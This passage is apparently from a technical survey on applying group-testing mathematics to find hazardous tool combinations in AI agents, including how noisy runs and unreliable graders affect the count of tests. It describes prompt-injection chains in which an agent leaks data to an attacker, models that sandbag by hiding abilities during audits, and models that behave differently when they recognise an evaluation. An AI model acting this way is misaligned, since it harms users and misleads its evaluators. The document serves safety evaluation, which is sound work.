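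If every hazardous combination has exactly *r* tools, the evaluator can choose *p* so that a test contains about one of them on average. Any other set of *r* tools then appears in about one test in *s*, so the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to *s*. Overlaps between combinations complicate this argument, but Angluin and Chen handle them by also drawing tests that always include part of a known combination. Their algorithm finds every combination with high probability, and the number of tests it needs grows as 2^(4*r*) × *s* times a polynomial in *r* and log *n*.

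For small problems, the constants matter more than the growth rate. With triples, 2^(4*r*) is 4,096. Angluin and Chen's general method for building an independent covering family would use about 12,000 tests to verify the five separate triples, more than the crude method needs in total. The general method has to work for any pattern of overlap, while the 55 random sets and the eight designed ones rely on the triples being separate.

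It also helps if the combinations are nearly equal in size. Angluin and Chen prove that if the largest and smallest differ by δ tools, the worst-case number of evaluations grows with *s* to the power 1 + δ/2. For pairs and triples, δ = 1 and the power is 1.5. In the 24-tool example, the sizes are two and six, so δ = 4 and the power is 3.

### Combinations that share few tools

*Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022) studies hazardous combinations that have no items in common. If the evaluator knows in advance that the combinations don't overlap, one more test after finding the five triples can show that none remain. The evaluator switches off the 15 tools in those triples and tests the other 25 together. A safe verdict rules out further hazardous combinations of any size, because any other combination would have to consist entirely of those 25 tools.

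Because the combinations are separate, their sizes add up to at most *n*, so repeated halving takes on the order of *n* log *n* tests, however large the combinations are. An algorithm by Balkanski and colleagues reduces the waiting time, using about *n* log⁵ *n* tests in about log³ *n* rounds, ignoring constants. It draws random sets until each combination has appeared in some set without any other. Removing any one member of the combination then makes that set safe, which identifies the members. With 40 tools, log₂³ *n* is about 151, so the formula doesn't show that the algorithm would need fewer rounds than halving at this scale.

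They also allow each item to belong to up to *d* combinations, and the largest combination to be up to ρ times the size of the smallest. The number of tests is then on the order of (2*n*)^(ρ*d*+1) × log² *n*, whatever the size of the combinations. But with 40 tools, combinations of equal size and at most two combinations per tool, the first factor alone is 512,000.

When there are few tools, randomly chosen combinations usually overlap. D'yachkov and colleagues use the fact that, for a fixed number of combinations, almost all arrangements have no overlap as *n* grows. Five triples chosen at random from 1,000 tools have no tools in common 91% of the time, but this falls to 7% with 40 tools. The figure of 160 tests therefore applies to a favourable arrangement, although some arrangements with shared tools are even easier to verify.

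### The likely structure of AI hazards

Many known hazards of AI agents depend on what each tool does, so the hazard remains if a tool is swapped for another with the same function. Wang and colleagues define their hazards by ten patterns of tool functions. One pattern is file reading plus network access, so every skill that reads files forms a candidate pair with every skill that reaches the network.

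*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) suggests that such hazards could overlap heavily, with many combinations sharing the same items. Among 1,360 servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the study found 121 with tools that bring in outside content, 149 with tools that read private data and 89 with tools that can send data out. Choosing one server from each group gives about 1.6 million possible triples, and each server in the last group would belong to about 18,000 of them. These triples are possible attack chains, not confirmed ones.

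This kind of overlap means that a full list takes many tests but a proof of safety takes few. Suppose that the 40 tools include five that bring in outside content, five that read private data and five that send data out, and that no tool has two of these functions. If every triple with one tool of each kind is hazardous, there are 125 hazardous combinations. Establishing each one requires at least one test with a harmful verdict, so a complete list takes at least 125 tests. But there are only three largest safe sets, each of which leaves out all five tools of one kind and keeps the other 35. Three tests are therefore enough to show that removing any one kind makes the agent safe.

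An evaluator who doesn't know each tool's function can find it by substitution. Testing with every tool on and then halving finds one hazardous triple in at most 21 tests. The evaluator then tries each of the other 37 tools in place of each member, which takes 111 more tests. A replacement that keeps the triple harmful has the same function as the tool it replaced. Testing the three safe sets brings the total to at most 135. Substitution could give wrong results if tools with the same function are not fully interchangeable, but if it missed a tool that completes a hazard, at least one of the last three tests would be harmful.

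Other hazards may not follow such a pattern. Zhang and colleagues found sets of three updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills or tools that were harmful only together. The harm may depend on the exact content of each update, not only on its kind. If so, the evaluator would have to search for individual combinations, and the number of evaluations needed would depend on how much the combinations differ in size.

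## Fixing every test in advance

An evaluator who chooses every test before seeing any results can run them all at once. In the running example, about 5,300 fixed tests are enough to find up to five hazardous triples among 40 tools, whichever tools the triples contain. That is about half as many tests as trying every set of up to three tools. If the triples are scattered and share no tools, about 200 tests find them all and leave about one false alarm on average. Adding a second round can reduce the total to about 150, close to the 160 tests the adaptive search uses.

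Adaptive plans need fewer tests, but fixed ones take less time, as Michel and Scott note in *Lower bounds for graph reconstruction with maximal independent set queries* (2024). At an hour per test, 160 tests in sequence take almost a week, while a fixed list takes an hour if there are enough copies of the agent to run every test at once. An evaluator who has access to a model for only a few days may not have time for a long sequence. Publishing the list beforehand also makes the results more credible, because the evaluator can't choose later tests to favour a preferred result.

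### A list of nine tests

Suppose an agent has 12 tools, labelled A to L, and at most one hazardous combination, which consists of one or two tools. Testing every tool and every pair would take 78 tests, but the nine below are enough. Each switches off the four tools listed and leaves the other eight on.

| Test | Tools off |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, G, L |
| 2 | A, E, H, K |
| 3 | A, F, I, J |
| 4 | B, D, I, K |
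| 5 | B, E, G, J |
| 6 | B, F, H, L |
| 7 | C, D, H, J |
| 8 | C, E, I, L |
| 9 | C, F, G, K |

If A and E are the hazardous pair, tests 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 are safe, because each switches off A, E or both. The other four are harmful. To decode the results, the evaluator crosses out every tool that was on in a safe test and every pair that was on together in one, which leaves only the pair A and E.

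The list works for any pair because each tool is off in three tests and no two tools are off together more than once. For any harmless pair, the hazardous combination includes a tool outside the pair. That tool is off in three tests, and each member of the pair is off in at most one of those three. So in at least one test, both members of the pair are on and the hazardous combination is incomplete. That test gives a safe verdict, which clears the pair.

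A *cover-free family* is a list of tests in which, for any *r* items and any *s* others, some test includes all *r* items and none of the *s* others. The table is a cover-free family for *r* = 2 and *s* = 1. *Cover-free families on graphs* (Parida and Moura, 2026), which uses the equivalent lists with on and off swapped, gives nine tests as the minimum for 12 items. It also shows that an evaluator who knows which items can act together needs fewer tests. If the 12 tools form a ring and only neighbours can be hazardous together, seven tests are enough.

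### Why a cover-free family is enough, and nearly necessary

The same decoding works for up to *s* hazardous combinations of up to *r* items each. If a set of up to *r* items contains no hazardous combination, then each hazardous combination has at least one item outside that set. Choosing one such item from each combination gives at most *s* items. Some test in the family includes the whole harmless set and none of the chosen items, so its result is safe and clears the set. A hazardous combination never appears in a safe test, so it stays on the list, as does any larger set that contains it. The evaluator then drops any listed set that contains another.

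The evaluator has to assume a limit on *s* before starting. If there are more hazards than the limit, some harmless sets may stay on the list, but the evaluator still never crosses out a real hazard, provided every verdict is right.

D'yachkov and colleagues report that any fixed list that always works must be cover-free for *r* items and *s* − 1 others, only one fewer than the decoding argument uses. An example with five hazardous triples shows why. Suppose no test has A, B and C on while D, E, F and G are all off. If the hazards include ABD, ABE, ABF and ABG, every test with A, B and C on contains at least one of these four and is harmful whether or not ABC is a fifth hazard.

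### The cost of a guarantee for every arrangement

A simple way to build a cover-free family is to switch each tool on at random with probability *r*/(*s* + *r*). This value gives each test the best chance of including *r* given items and excluding *s* others. In the running example it is 3/8, and the chance is

(3/8)³ × (5/8)⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. There are C(40, 3) × C(37, 5), or about 4.3 billion, ways to choose three tools and five others, and the list needs a suitable test for every one. The probability that *m* random tests all fail for one particular choice is about (1 − 0.005)^*m*. Multiplying by 4.3 billion gives an upper limit on the probability that the list fails for any choice. This falls below 1% at about 5,300 tests.

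A better design switches on exactly 15 randomly chosen tools in each test. The same calculation then gives about 4,800 tests. It also proves that some list of about 3,900 tests works, although a random list of that length may not.

The known lower bound for cover-free families, which Abasi and colleagues cite, grows as *N*(*s*, *r*) log *n*, where

*N*(*s*, *r*) = C(*s* + *r*, *r*) × (*s* + *r*) / log C(*s* + *r*, *r*)

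With five triples and 40 tools, the expression is about 410. It leaves out an unknown constant factor, so it indicates only that the answer is on the order of a few hundred.

Any list that always works must be cover-free for three tools and four others, and there are about 653 million ways to choose the three and the four. One test can separate the three from the four in at most 6.0 million of these cases, when it has 17 tools on. The list therefore needs at least 109 tests, and the shortest possible list has between 109 and about 3,900.

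The saving over exhaustive search disappears quickly as the number of hazards grows. With seven hazardous triples instead of five, a random list needs about 13,500 tests, more than the 10,700 of the crude method. Better constructions can only delay this. Michel and Scott prove that, for fixed *r*, the size of a cover-free family grows at least as fast as the smaller of *n*^*r* and *s*^(*r*+1) log *n* / log *s*. Once *s* exceeds roughly *n*^(*r*/(*r*+1)), no fixed list beats testing every set of *r* items by more than a constant factor. For triples among 40 tools, this expression is about 16.

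Even when each hazard is a single tool, fixing every test in advance can save few tests at this scale. Huang and Liu (2026), in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, confirmed a 1985 conjecture by proving that a cover-free family for *s* hazardous items needs at least *s*² + *s* + 2 tests to handle more items than it has tests. For five hazardous tools, that minimum is 32 tests, so a cover-free family for 40 tools could save at most eight tests compared with testing each tool by itself.

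Many of the tests are needed because one list must work for every possible arrangement of hazards. An evaluator might instead accept a 1% chance that a randomly drawn list fails for the arrangement that actually exists. The calculation then has to cover only the 9,880 triples, not 4.3 billion choices, and about 2,700 tests are enough. *On Learning Graphs with Edge-Detecting Queries* (Abasi and Bshouty, 2018) reports the same kind of gap for hazardous pairs. The number of tests grows roughly as *s*³ log *n* for a fixed list that always works, and as *s*² log *n* for a random list with a small chance of error.

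### Hazards in random places

The hardest arrangements may be unusual. Austhof and colleagues assume that every set of *r* items has the same small chance of being hazardous, independently of the others. Under that assumption, they prove that a number of random tests equal to

*r* × e × *s* × log *n*

is enough for the simple decoding described above, where e is about 2.718 and *s* is the expected number of hazards. In the running example, this is about 150 tests with natural logarithms and 217 with base-2 logarithms. The theorem describes what happens as the number of items grows without limit, so neither figure is a guarantee for 40 tools.

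The number of tests needed for 40 tools can be calculated directly if the five hazardous triples share no tools and each test switches on each tool with probability one half. After 150 tests, an average of about six harmless triples remain as false alarms. After 200 tests the average is 0.8, and a 99% chance of no false alarms takes about 320 tests. Roughly 200 tests is therefore realistic if the evaluator can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

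About 49% of these tests are harmful, close to the even split that gives the most information. Each test has a 6.4% chance of clearing a harmless triple that shares no tool with any hazard, compared with 0.5% for the hardest triples in the worst-case calculation.

Austhof and colleagues describe a second decoder that also uses harmful verdicts. It looks for harmful tests in which only one triple has not been cleared. If all hazards are triples, that triple must be hazardous. The evaluator can then separate confirmed hazards from merely suspicious sets without running more tests.

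### The time needed to decode the results

Simple decoding compares every triple with every safe test. For 40 tools and 200 tests, this takes at most about two million comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. A marketplace with 10,000 skills has about 167 billion triples, so decoding time starts to matter.

*A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* gives a method for finding triples without listing them all. It divides the items into blocks, each block into three smaller blocks, and so on down to single items. The tests at each level switch whole blocks on or off. The decoder starts with triples of large blocks and discards any triple whose blocks were all on in a safe test. It then splits the blocks in each remaining triple, which produces up to 84 triples of smaller blocks to check at the next level. The evaluator can still run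 all the tests at once, because only the decoding goes level by level.

For randomly placed triples, the number of tests grows as *s* log *n*, the same rate as for simple decoding. Decoding time grows as *s*^(5/3) log² *s* log *n*, or slightly more slowly when hazards are dense, whereas simple decoding time grows at least as fast as *n*³. The guarantee is useless for 40 tools because the constants in the proof require more than two billion tests per hazardous triple. *Non-Adaptive Learning of Sparse Erdős–Rényi Graphs via Affine Splitting* (Ta, 2026) gives a better result for pairs, with the number of tests and the decoding time both growing as *s* log *n*. Its decoder calculates which test two blocks share instead of searching for it.

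Reducing the number of tests would usually help an evaluator of AI agents more than speeding up decoding, because each test requires running the agent at least once, while each decoding step is a simple comparison.

### Hazards that share tools

It is doubtful that hazards are placed at random in AI agents, because they are likely to share a few powerful tools, such as those that send data out. Abasi and Bshouty use this kind of arrangement to prove that many tests are needed when all of them are fixed in advance.

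In their argument for pairs, one tool in a group of *s*/2 is a hub. It is hazardous with each of the other *s*/2 − 1 tools in the group and with *s*/2 unknown tools outside it. A test without the hub is always safe, and a test with the hub and another tool from the group is always harmful. So only a test that includes the hub and no other tool from the group can provide information about the unknown tools.

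An adaptive evaluator could find the hub first and then concentrate on it. An evaluator with a fixed list doesn't know which tool is the hub, so the list needs a separate batch of tests for each possibility. Each batch needs on the order of *s* log *n* tests, which gives *s*² log *n* in total. Choosing tests at random doesn't avoid this requirement, because the bound holds even if the evaluator accepts a small chance of error.

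The running example shows a similar effect with triples. In each row of the table, five triples among 40 tools are hazardous, and each random test switches on each tool with probability one half.

| Arrangement of the five triples | Average false alarms after 200 tests | Tests for a 99% chance of no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No tools in common | 0.8 | 320 |
| One tool common to all five | 9 | 630 |
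| Two tools common to all five | 15 | 2,070 |

In the last row, suppose the two common tools are a file reader and an email sender, which are dangerous together only if one of five other tools is also on. To show that the reader and sender are safe with a tool outside those five, a test must have all three on and those five off, which happens in only one random test in 256.

A fixed list of tests does much worse on some patterns. In the earlier example, one tool from each of three kinds forms a hazard, giving 125 hazardous triples. After 200 random tests, about 2,400 of the 9,755 harmless triples would remain as false alarms. The evaluator would at least have a warning that the assumptions were wrong, because about 91% of the tests would show harm instead of the expected 49%.

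An evaluator who expects such a pattern can design the tests for it. Bui and Scarlett study hazards that need one item of each kind. For two kinds, with *a* items in the larger and *b* in the smaller, the number of tests in their randomised fixed design grows as (*a*²/*b*) log *n*. Five tools that read private data and five that send data out make 25 hazardous pairs. Ignoring constants, log *n* is multiplied by 5 in this case, compared with 25² = 625 for a fixed design built without assuming any pattern. The evaluator has to know roughly how many tools of each kind there are, but not which ones.

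### Two or three rounds

With a second round, false alarms matter much less, because the evaluator can test each remaining set by itself. Suppose the first round has 120 random tests. If the five triples share no tools, about 23 false alarms remain on average, along with the five real hazards. Testing them all brings the total to about 148. The total is about 172 if all five triples share one tool, and about 147 if they share two.

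This plan gives the right answer for any arrangement of hazards of up to three tools, as long as the verdicts are correct. By the end, every set of up to three tools has either appeared in a safe test or been tested on its own. Only the number of tests in the second round is uncertain. With the 125 hazards formed by three kinds of tool, more than 4,000 sets would remain to be tested after the first round, while the adaptive substitution method would need at most 135 tests.

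Abasi and Bshouty work out how the number of tests needed to find hazardous pairs falls with each extra round. The table gives the growth rates for an evaluator who knows how many pairs are hazardous and accepts a small chance of error. The last column ignores constants.

| Rounds | Number of tests grows as | Factor multiplying log *n* for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s*² log *n* | 10,000 |
| 2 | *s*^(4/3) log *n* | 464 |
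| 3 | *s* log *n* | 100 |

Most of the reduction in tests comes from the second round, and a third round is enough to match the growth rate of a fully adaptive search. An evaluator who wants certainty can reach each of the same three rates by adding one round, so *s* log *n* takes four rounds. The number of tests then depends on chance, so the rates describe its average.

D'yachkov and colleagues prove that two rounds can also be nearly optimal for larger combinations, for almost all arrangements. As *n* grows, the total number of tests approaches *sr* log₂ *n*, the same as for their adaptive search. The first round repeatedly divides the items at random into *s* groups, until every group contains exactly one complete hazardous combination. The second round searches all the groups at the same time. With five separate triples, a random division into five groups succeeds only about once in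 254 million attempts. As with their adaptive theorem, the formula leaves out the tests these attempts require.

A few rounds are not enough if hazardous combinations can be any size. Balkanski and colleagues prove this even for combinations that share no items. If the number of tests grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to log log *n*.

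## When a run can miss a real hazard

All the counts so far assume that every verdict is right. In practice, agents behave differently from run to run, and the people or programs that grade them make mistakes. If a hazardous set of tools causes harm in only 30% of runs, the counting bound for the running example rises from 60 tests to about 340 runs. Repeating runs corrects random errors, but it can't reveal a harm that the evaluators fail to elicit.

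In the email example, where an agent that reads and sends mail leaks contract figures to an attacker, a verdict can go wrong in three ways:

- **Chance miss.** The agent often obeys the attacker's message but happens to ignore it this time. A fresh run may show the harm.
- **False alarm.** The agent sends a colleague a harmless summary, and the grader counts it as a leak.
- **Elicitation failure.** The attacker's message is too clumsy to fool the agent, though a better one would. Every run uses the same message, so the set tests as safe every time.

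### Chance misses

If each run shows the harm with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the probability that 20 runs all miss it is 0.7^20, or 0.08%. The evaluator can stop at the first harmful run, which takes 3.3 runs on average to reach. A safe verdict requires all 20, so safe verdicts account for most of the runs.

Suppose half of the 90 halving tests in the 160-test adaptive search are harmful, which gives the whole search 50 harmful tests and 110 safe ones. At 20 runs per safe verdict, the search takes about 2,400 runs, 93% of them for safe verdicts. Replacing the 55 random safe sets at the end with the eight designed ones removes 29% of the tests but 40% of the runs. The chance that at least one of the 50 harmful tests passes as safe is about 4%. Using 24 runs per safe verdict lowers it to below 1%.

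Agents vary this much in practice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. They combined three models with two *scaffolds*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and ran each setup ten times at each of two randomness settings. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, even with randomness set to zero. Results on individual tasks varied far more. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. The result for more than a third of the tasks therefore depended on which of the five runs an evaluator looked at.

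*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that, across four tasks, 42% of agent configurations finished their work in some runs but not in others, with a range of 18% to 72% depending on the task. These studies measured useful work, not harm, but an agent that only sometimes completes a useful multi-step task will probably be just as inconsistent on a harmful one.

The 0.08% figure also assumes that the runs are independent, which depends on how the evaluator chooses scenarios. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task, and more runs per task average out only the second. Suppose a hazardous set causes harm in 60% of runs in half of the possible scenarios and never in the other half, for an average of 30%. An evaluator who runs one randomly chosen scenario twenty times will miss the hazard about half the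 time, compared with 0.08% of the time if each run uses a new scenario.

### Errors by the grader

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily users can talk leading models into helping with weapons or cyberattacks. When checked against human labels on 600 outputs, its automated grader missed 23.6% of the harmful outputs overall and 33% of those in biology. It also flagged 2.3% of the harmless outputs as harmful.

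If such a grader misses harmful outputs at random, a harm that occurs in 30% of runs gets flagged in only 23% of all runs, and the evaluator needs 27 runs instead of 20. False alarms are a bigger problem, because each extra run adds another chance of one. If one flagged run is enough for a harmful verdict, 47% of safe sets would be judged harmful within 27 runs.

The easiest remedy is for a person to check each flagged output. A safe set produces only about 0.6 false flags in 27 runs, so the person has little to read. Without human checks, the evaluator has to require several flagged runs before judging a set harmful. Keeping both kinds of error below 0.1% would then take 68 runs per test, with at least seven flagged runs needed for a harmful verdict.

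Some graders are much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated graders with the majority view of human labellers on 596 outputs. Three were small general-purpose language models, which caught 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful outputs. If a harm occurred in 30% of runs, the weakest grader would detect it in fewer than 2% of all runs, and the evaluator would need about 390 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 0.1%. The fourth grader, a model trained for the job, caught 97% of the harmful outputs, but its published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag nearly every safe set at least once in 20 runs.

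These calculations assume that grading mistakes are independent. A grader that doesn't recognise a particular kind of harm will miss it in every run, so more runs don't help.

### The counting bound in runs

A test with a perfect verdict provides at most one bit of information, but a run that can miss the harm provides less. Information theorists call the maximum average amount the *capacity* of a channel. A channel with misses but no false alarms is a *Z-channel*. If a hazardous set causes harm with probability *h* in each run, the capacity is

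*C* = log₂(1 + *h*(1 − *h*)^((1 − *h*)/*h*))

For *h* = 0.3, the capacity is about 0.18 bits per run. It is less than 0.3 bits because a safe run no longer proves that the set is safe. Identifying the five triples in the running example requires 59.4 bits, so the evaluator needs about 340 runs.

| Share of runs in which a hazardous set causes harm | Runs for a miss rate below 0.1% | Bits per run | Counting bound in runs |
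|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| 30% | 20 | 0.18 | 340 |
| 10% | 66 | 0.055 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 688 | 0.0053 | 11,200 |

*The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) states this limit for Dorfman's problem, and Aldridge and colleagues note that it applies to both adaptive and fixed designs. The argument treats the hidden items as a message and the test results as a noisy transmission of it. It also holds when the message is a list of hazardous triples, but it assumes that every harmful set causes harm at the same rate. If two hazards each cause harm in 30% of runs, a set containing both might cause harm in 51%, and an evaluator who used that difference could need somewhat fewer runs.

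Repeating each test until its verdict is reliable takes about twice the minimum number of runs. Even a plan that needed only 60 tests, half of them on harmful sets, would take about 700 runs. An evaluator can do better by spreading single runs over many different sets and decoding all the results together. For single defective items, *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) proves that three rounds are enough to reach the minimum as the number of items grows, if misses are the only errors. *Group Testing with General Correlation Using Hypergraphs* (2024) cites a related result for other kinds of error, a method that finds almost all the defective items with close to the minimum number of tests, in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of defectives. For combinations, the minimum may be out of reach, since some arrangements need far more tests than the counting bound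 even when every verdict is right.

### One wrong verdict in a halving search

In the 16-tool example, the hazard consists of file search (4), the archive opener (10) and the email sender (13). The third test has tools 3 to 16 on and should be harmful. If the agent happens to behave safely, the evaluator wrongly concludes that the calculator (1) or the calendar (2) is necessary. The next test, with tools 2 to 16 on, is harmful, so the evaluator concludes that the calendar is the necessary one. The evaluator then finds the three real members and reports four tools, including the calendar by mistake.

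A false alarm does more damage. The first test has tools 9 to 16 on and should be safe. If the grader wrongly flags it, the evaluator discards the first eight tools, including file search. The remaining tools can't cause the harm, so every later test is safe, and the search wrongly identifies the notepad, the archive opener and the spell-checker in turn.

If the evaluator knows that hazards have at most three tools, a final check of the first three tools found exposes both errors, because those tools are safe together. Without a size limit, the evaluator can retest the combination found, turning off one tool at a time. In the first case, the harm persists without the calendar, which shows that the calendar isn't necessary.

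Catching a wrong test result earlier saves more tests. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses the simplest protection, repeating every test and taking a majority vote. The number of repetitions has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and the paper shows that a more sophisticated search avoids these extra tests. Majority voting is also the wrong rule when a hazardous combination causes harm in fewer than half of runs. If it causes harm in 30% of runs, a majority vote over 20 runs misses it 98% of the time.

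Backtracking usually takes fewer evaluations. *Compressed Communication Complexity of Longest Common Prefixes* (2018) describes a halving search as a walk that can step back when a check fails. In a search for hazards, the evaluator would repeatedly check that the kept set is harmful and that it becomes safe without the undecided group. If either check fails, the evaluator undoes the last step. As long as each verdict is wrong less than half the time, the search tends towards the right answer, and the number of steps for one search among *n* items with overall error probability *Q* grows as log(*n*/*Q*). A single run that misses 70% of harms doesn't meet that condition, but two runs together miss 49%, and three miss 34%.

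Any search needs more tests when verdicts can be wrong. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that finding one position among *n* takes at least about (log₂ *n*) / *I* tests, where *I* is the number of bits of information per verdict. If 10% of verdicts are wrong in each direction, each verdict carries 0.53 bits. Finding one necessary tool among 40 then takes at least about ten tests, compared with six if every verdict is right.

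### Fixed lists that tolerate errors

When the list of tests is fixed and the simple decoder is used, a false alarm only wastes a test that could have cleared some harmless sets, but a miss rules out a real hazard. In *Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, Scarlett and Johnson (2018) found a similar contrast for individual defective items. Channels with only misses can behave quite differently in group testing from channels with only false alarms, even though both have the same capacity.

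In the list of 200 random tests for five triples with no tools in common, about 97 tests are harmful. If each safe verdict requires 20 runs, there is a 7% chance that at least one harmful test passes as safe, and the decoder then misses at least one real hazard.

The evaluator can reduce the chance of missing a hazard to about 0.2% by crossing out a triple only after two safe verdicts. Leaving as few false alarms as before then takes about 265 tests, or about 3,100 runs in total. Reaching the same reliability with the original 200 tests would take 31 runs per safe verdict and about 3,500 runs in total, so requiring two verdicts saves about a tenth of the runs.

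This calculation assumes that errors are random. Some theorists instead allow a fixed fraction of the answers to be wrong, wherever the errors fall. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes a model of this kind for halving, in which errors never exceed a set fraction of the questions asked so far. Abasi (2018) solves the corresponding problem for hazardous combinations, using a list of tests fixed in advance, in *Error-Tolerant Non-Adaptive Learning of a Hidden Hypergraph*. Earlier methods tolerated only a constant number of errors, relied on random choices, or took exponential time to identify the combinations from the results.

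Abasi's method uses a *dense* cover-free family of tests. For any *r* items and any *s* others, at least a fraction β of the tests, rather than just one test, include all of the *r* items and none of the *s* others. Every harmless set of up to *r* items therefore appears in at least that fraction of truly safe tests, while a hazardous set appears in none.

Suppose at most a fraction α of the verdicts are wrong, and β is slightly more than 2α. Even if every error affects a test containing the same harmless set, that set still appears with a safe verdict in more than a fraction α of all tests. A hazardous set can appear with a safe verdict in at most a fraction α, because all of those verdicts must be errors. The evaluator therefore counts the safe verdicts for each set and keeps the sets whose count is at most a fraction α of all tests.

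The direct method tolerates few errors, because β can't exceed 1/C(*r* + *s*, *r*), which is 1 in 56 for five triples. With only 40 tools, the limit is tighter, because no test can separate more than 0.56% of the possible choices of three tools and five others. The method can therefore tolerate wrong verdicts in fewer than 0.28% of tests. Single runs that miss 70% of harms are far outside that limit, so the evaluator would still have to repeat them.

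The method also needs many tests. In the running example, Abasi's densest construction would use about 70,600 tests, compared with 10,700 for the crude method, and would tolerate about 88 wrong verdicts. A second algorithm decodes faster, but its number of tests grows as *r*^11 × (4*s*)^(*r*+7) × log *n*. For five triples, the first two factors multiply to 1.8 × 10¹⁸, over a million times the number of possible subsets of 40 tools. These results describe how the number of tests grows when there are many items and hazards. In the running example, repeating runs and requiring two safe verdicts takes far fewer tests.

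### Elicitation failures

In the study that measured variation between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2, a programming model, on the same 500 tasks with two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. None of the ten runs with the elaborate scaffold exceeded 37%, so an evaluator who had only that scaffold could have repeated the benchmark many times without suspecting that the model could score much higher. Changing only the randomness setting also made a difference for another model, which solved 31.4% of tasks at the recommended level and 20.4% at zero.

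Evaluators often treat their results as lower bounds for this reason. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats its measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete as lower bounds. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it evaluated and less on the rest. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and repeated chances to resubmit their answers, and still presents its results as a conservative lower bound. However, the results of *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* suggest that giving an agent more information about the task may help more than a larger budget or a stronger model.

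A model might also hide an ability during testing, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team studied the models' behaviour and internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably identify which ones were sandbagging. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance afterwards is weak evidence that a model was hiding something. The training is still useful to an evaluator who mainly wants to know what the model can do.

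Suppose there is a 5% chance that an evaluator's method can't draw out a particular hazard at all. If it can, each run shows the harm with probability 0.3. Twenty runs then miss the hazard with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7^20 ≈ 5.1%

A hundred runs reduce the chance of missing the hazard only to 5.0%. If the evaluator splits the 20 runs evenly between two methods that fail independently, the chance that both miss is (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7^10)², or 0.6%. Two similar methods would tend to miss the same hazards, so the benefit depends on how different the methods are.

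If there are five hazardous triples and each has a 5% chance of being missed, there is a 23% chance of missing at least one. The tests meant to prove the list complete wouldn't reveal the omission, because they use the same method and would give the same false result for that triple. The harm may also be harder to elicit in large sets, where extra tools can distract the agent or block the attack.

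### What zero harmful runs can establish

Twenty safe runs are strong evidence against a hazard that shows up in 30% of runs, but weak evidence against a rarer one. A harm that occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs, and one that occurs in 1% has an 82% chance. If 20 independent runs produce no harm, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 13.9%. After a larger number *N* of harmless runs, the limit is close to 3/*N*.

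*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 independent prompts. If the model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts, 299 would be enough. In the running example, testing each of the eight designed safe sets 299 times would take about 2,400 runs, as many as the whole 160-test search with 20 runs per safe verdict.

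Benchmarks often contain less evidence than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. Similarly, an adaptive attack in which an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, counts as one independent attempt.

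The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. If one attacker's message causes no harm in any run, the result puts an upper limit on how often that message works, but not on what a better attacker could achieve. But a single confirmed harmful run is enough to show that the agent can cause the harm.

To interpret a safe result, an evaluator needs to know how often the method detects a hazard that is present. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. For agents, the evaluator could switch on a combination already known to be hazardous, such as the mail reader and sender, and count how many runs show the leak. If 30% do, 20 runs per safe verdict is a reasonable choice for similar hazards. If none do, safe verdicts on other combinations are weak evidence of safety until the evaluator improves the method. A control can still make the method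 look better than it is if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves differently.

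## Using scores and transcripts instead of yes-or-no verdicts

The exponential lower bounds apply only to tests that return a yes-or-no verdict. If each test returned the number of hazardous combinations among the tools that are on, at most 78 tests would find all five triples in the running example and show that there are no others, even if the triples share tools. But measuring that number on a real agent would take enough extra runs to cancel the saving. Transcripts are more practical, because the record of a harmful run shows which tools the agent called. If each harmful run calls six tools, using transcripts reduces the search for five separate triples from 113 tests to 48.

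### What a count adds

The earlier example has 24 tools in six groups of four. Every pair within a group is a known hazard, and the one unknown hazardous combination has a tool from each group. Finding that combination can take 4,095 yes-or-no tests.

Twelve tests are enough if each one returns a count. The evaluator first switches off two tools in the first group and leaves the other 22 on. Those 22 tools contain 31 known pairs. If the count is 32, the unknown combination includes one of the two first-group tools that are still on. If the count is 31, it includes one of the two that are off. A second test identifies which of the two it is, and each of the other five groups also takes two tests.

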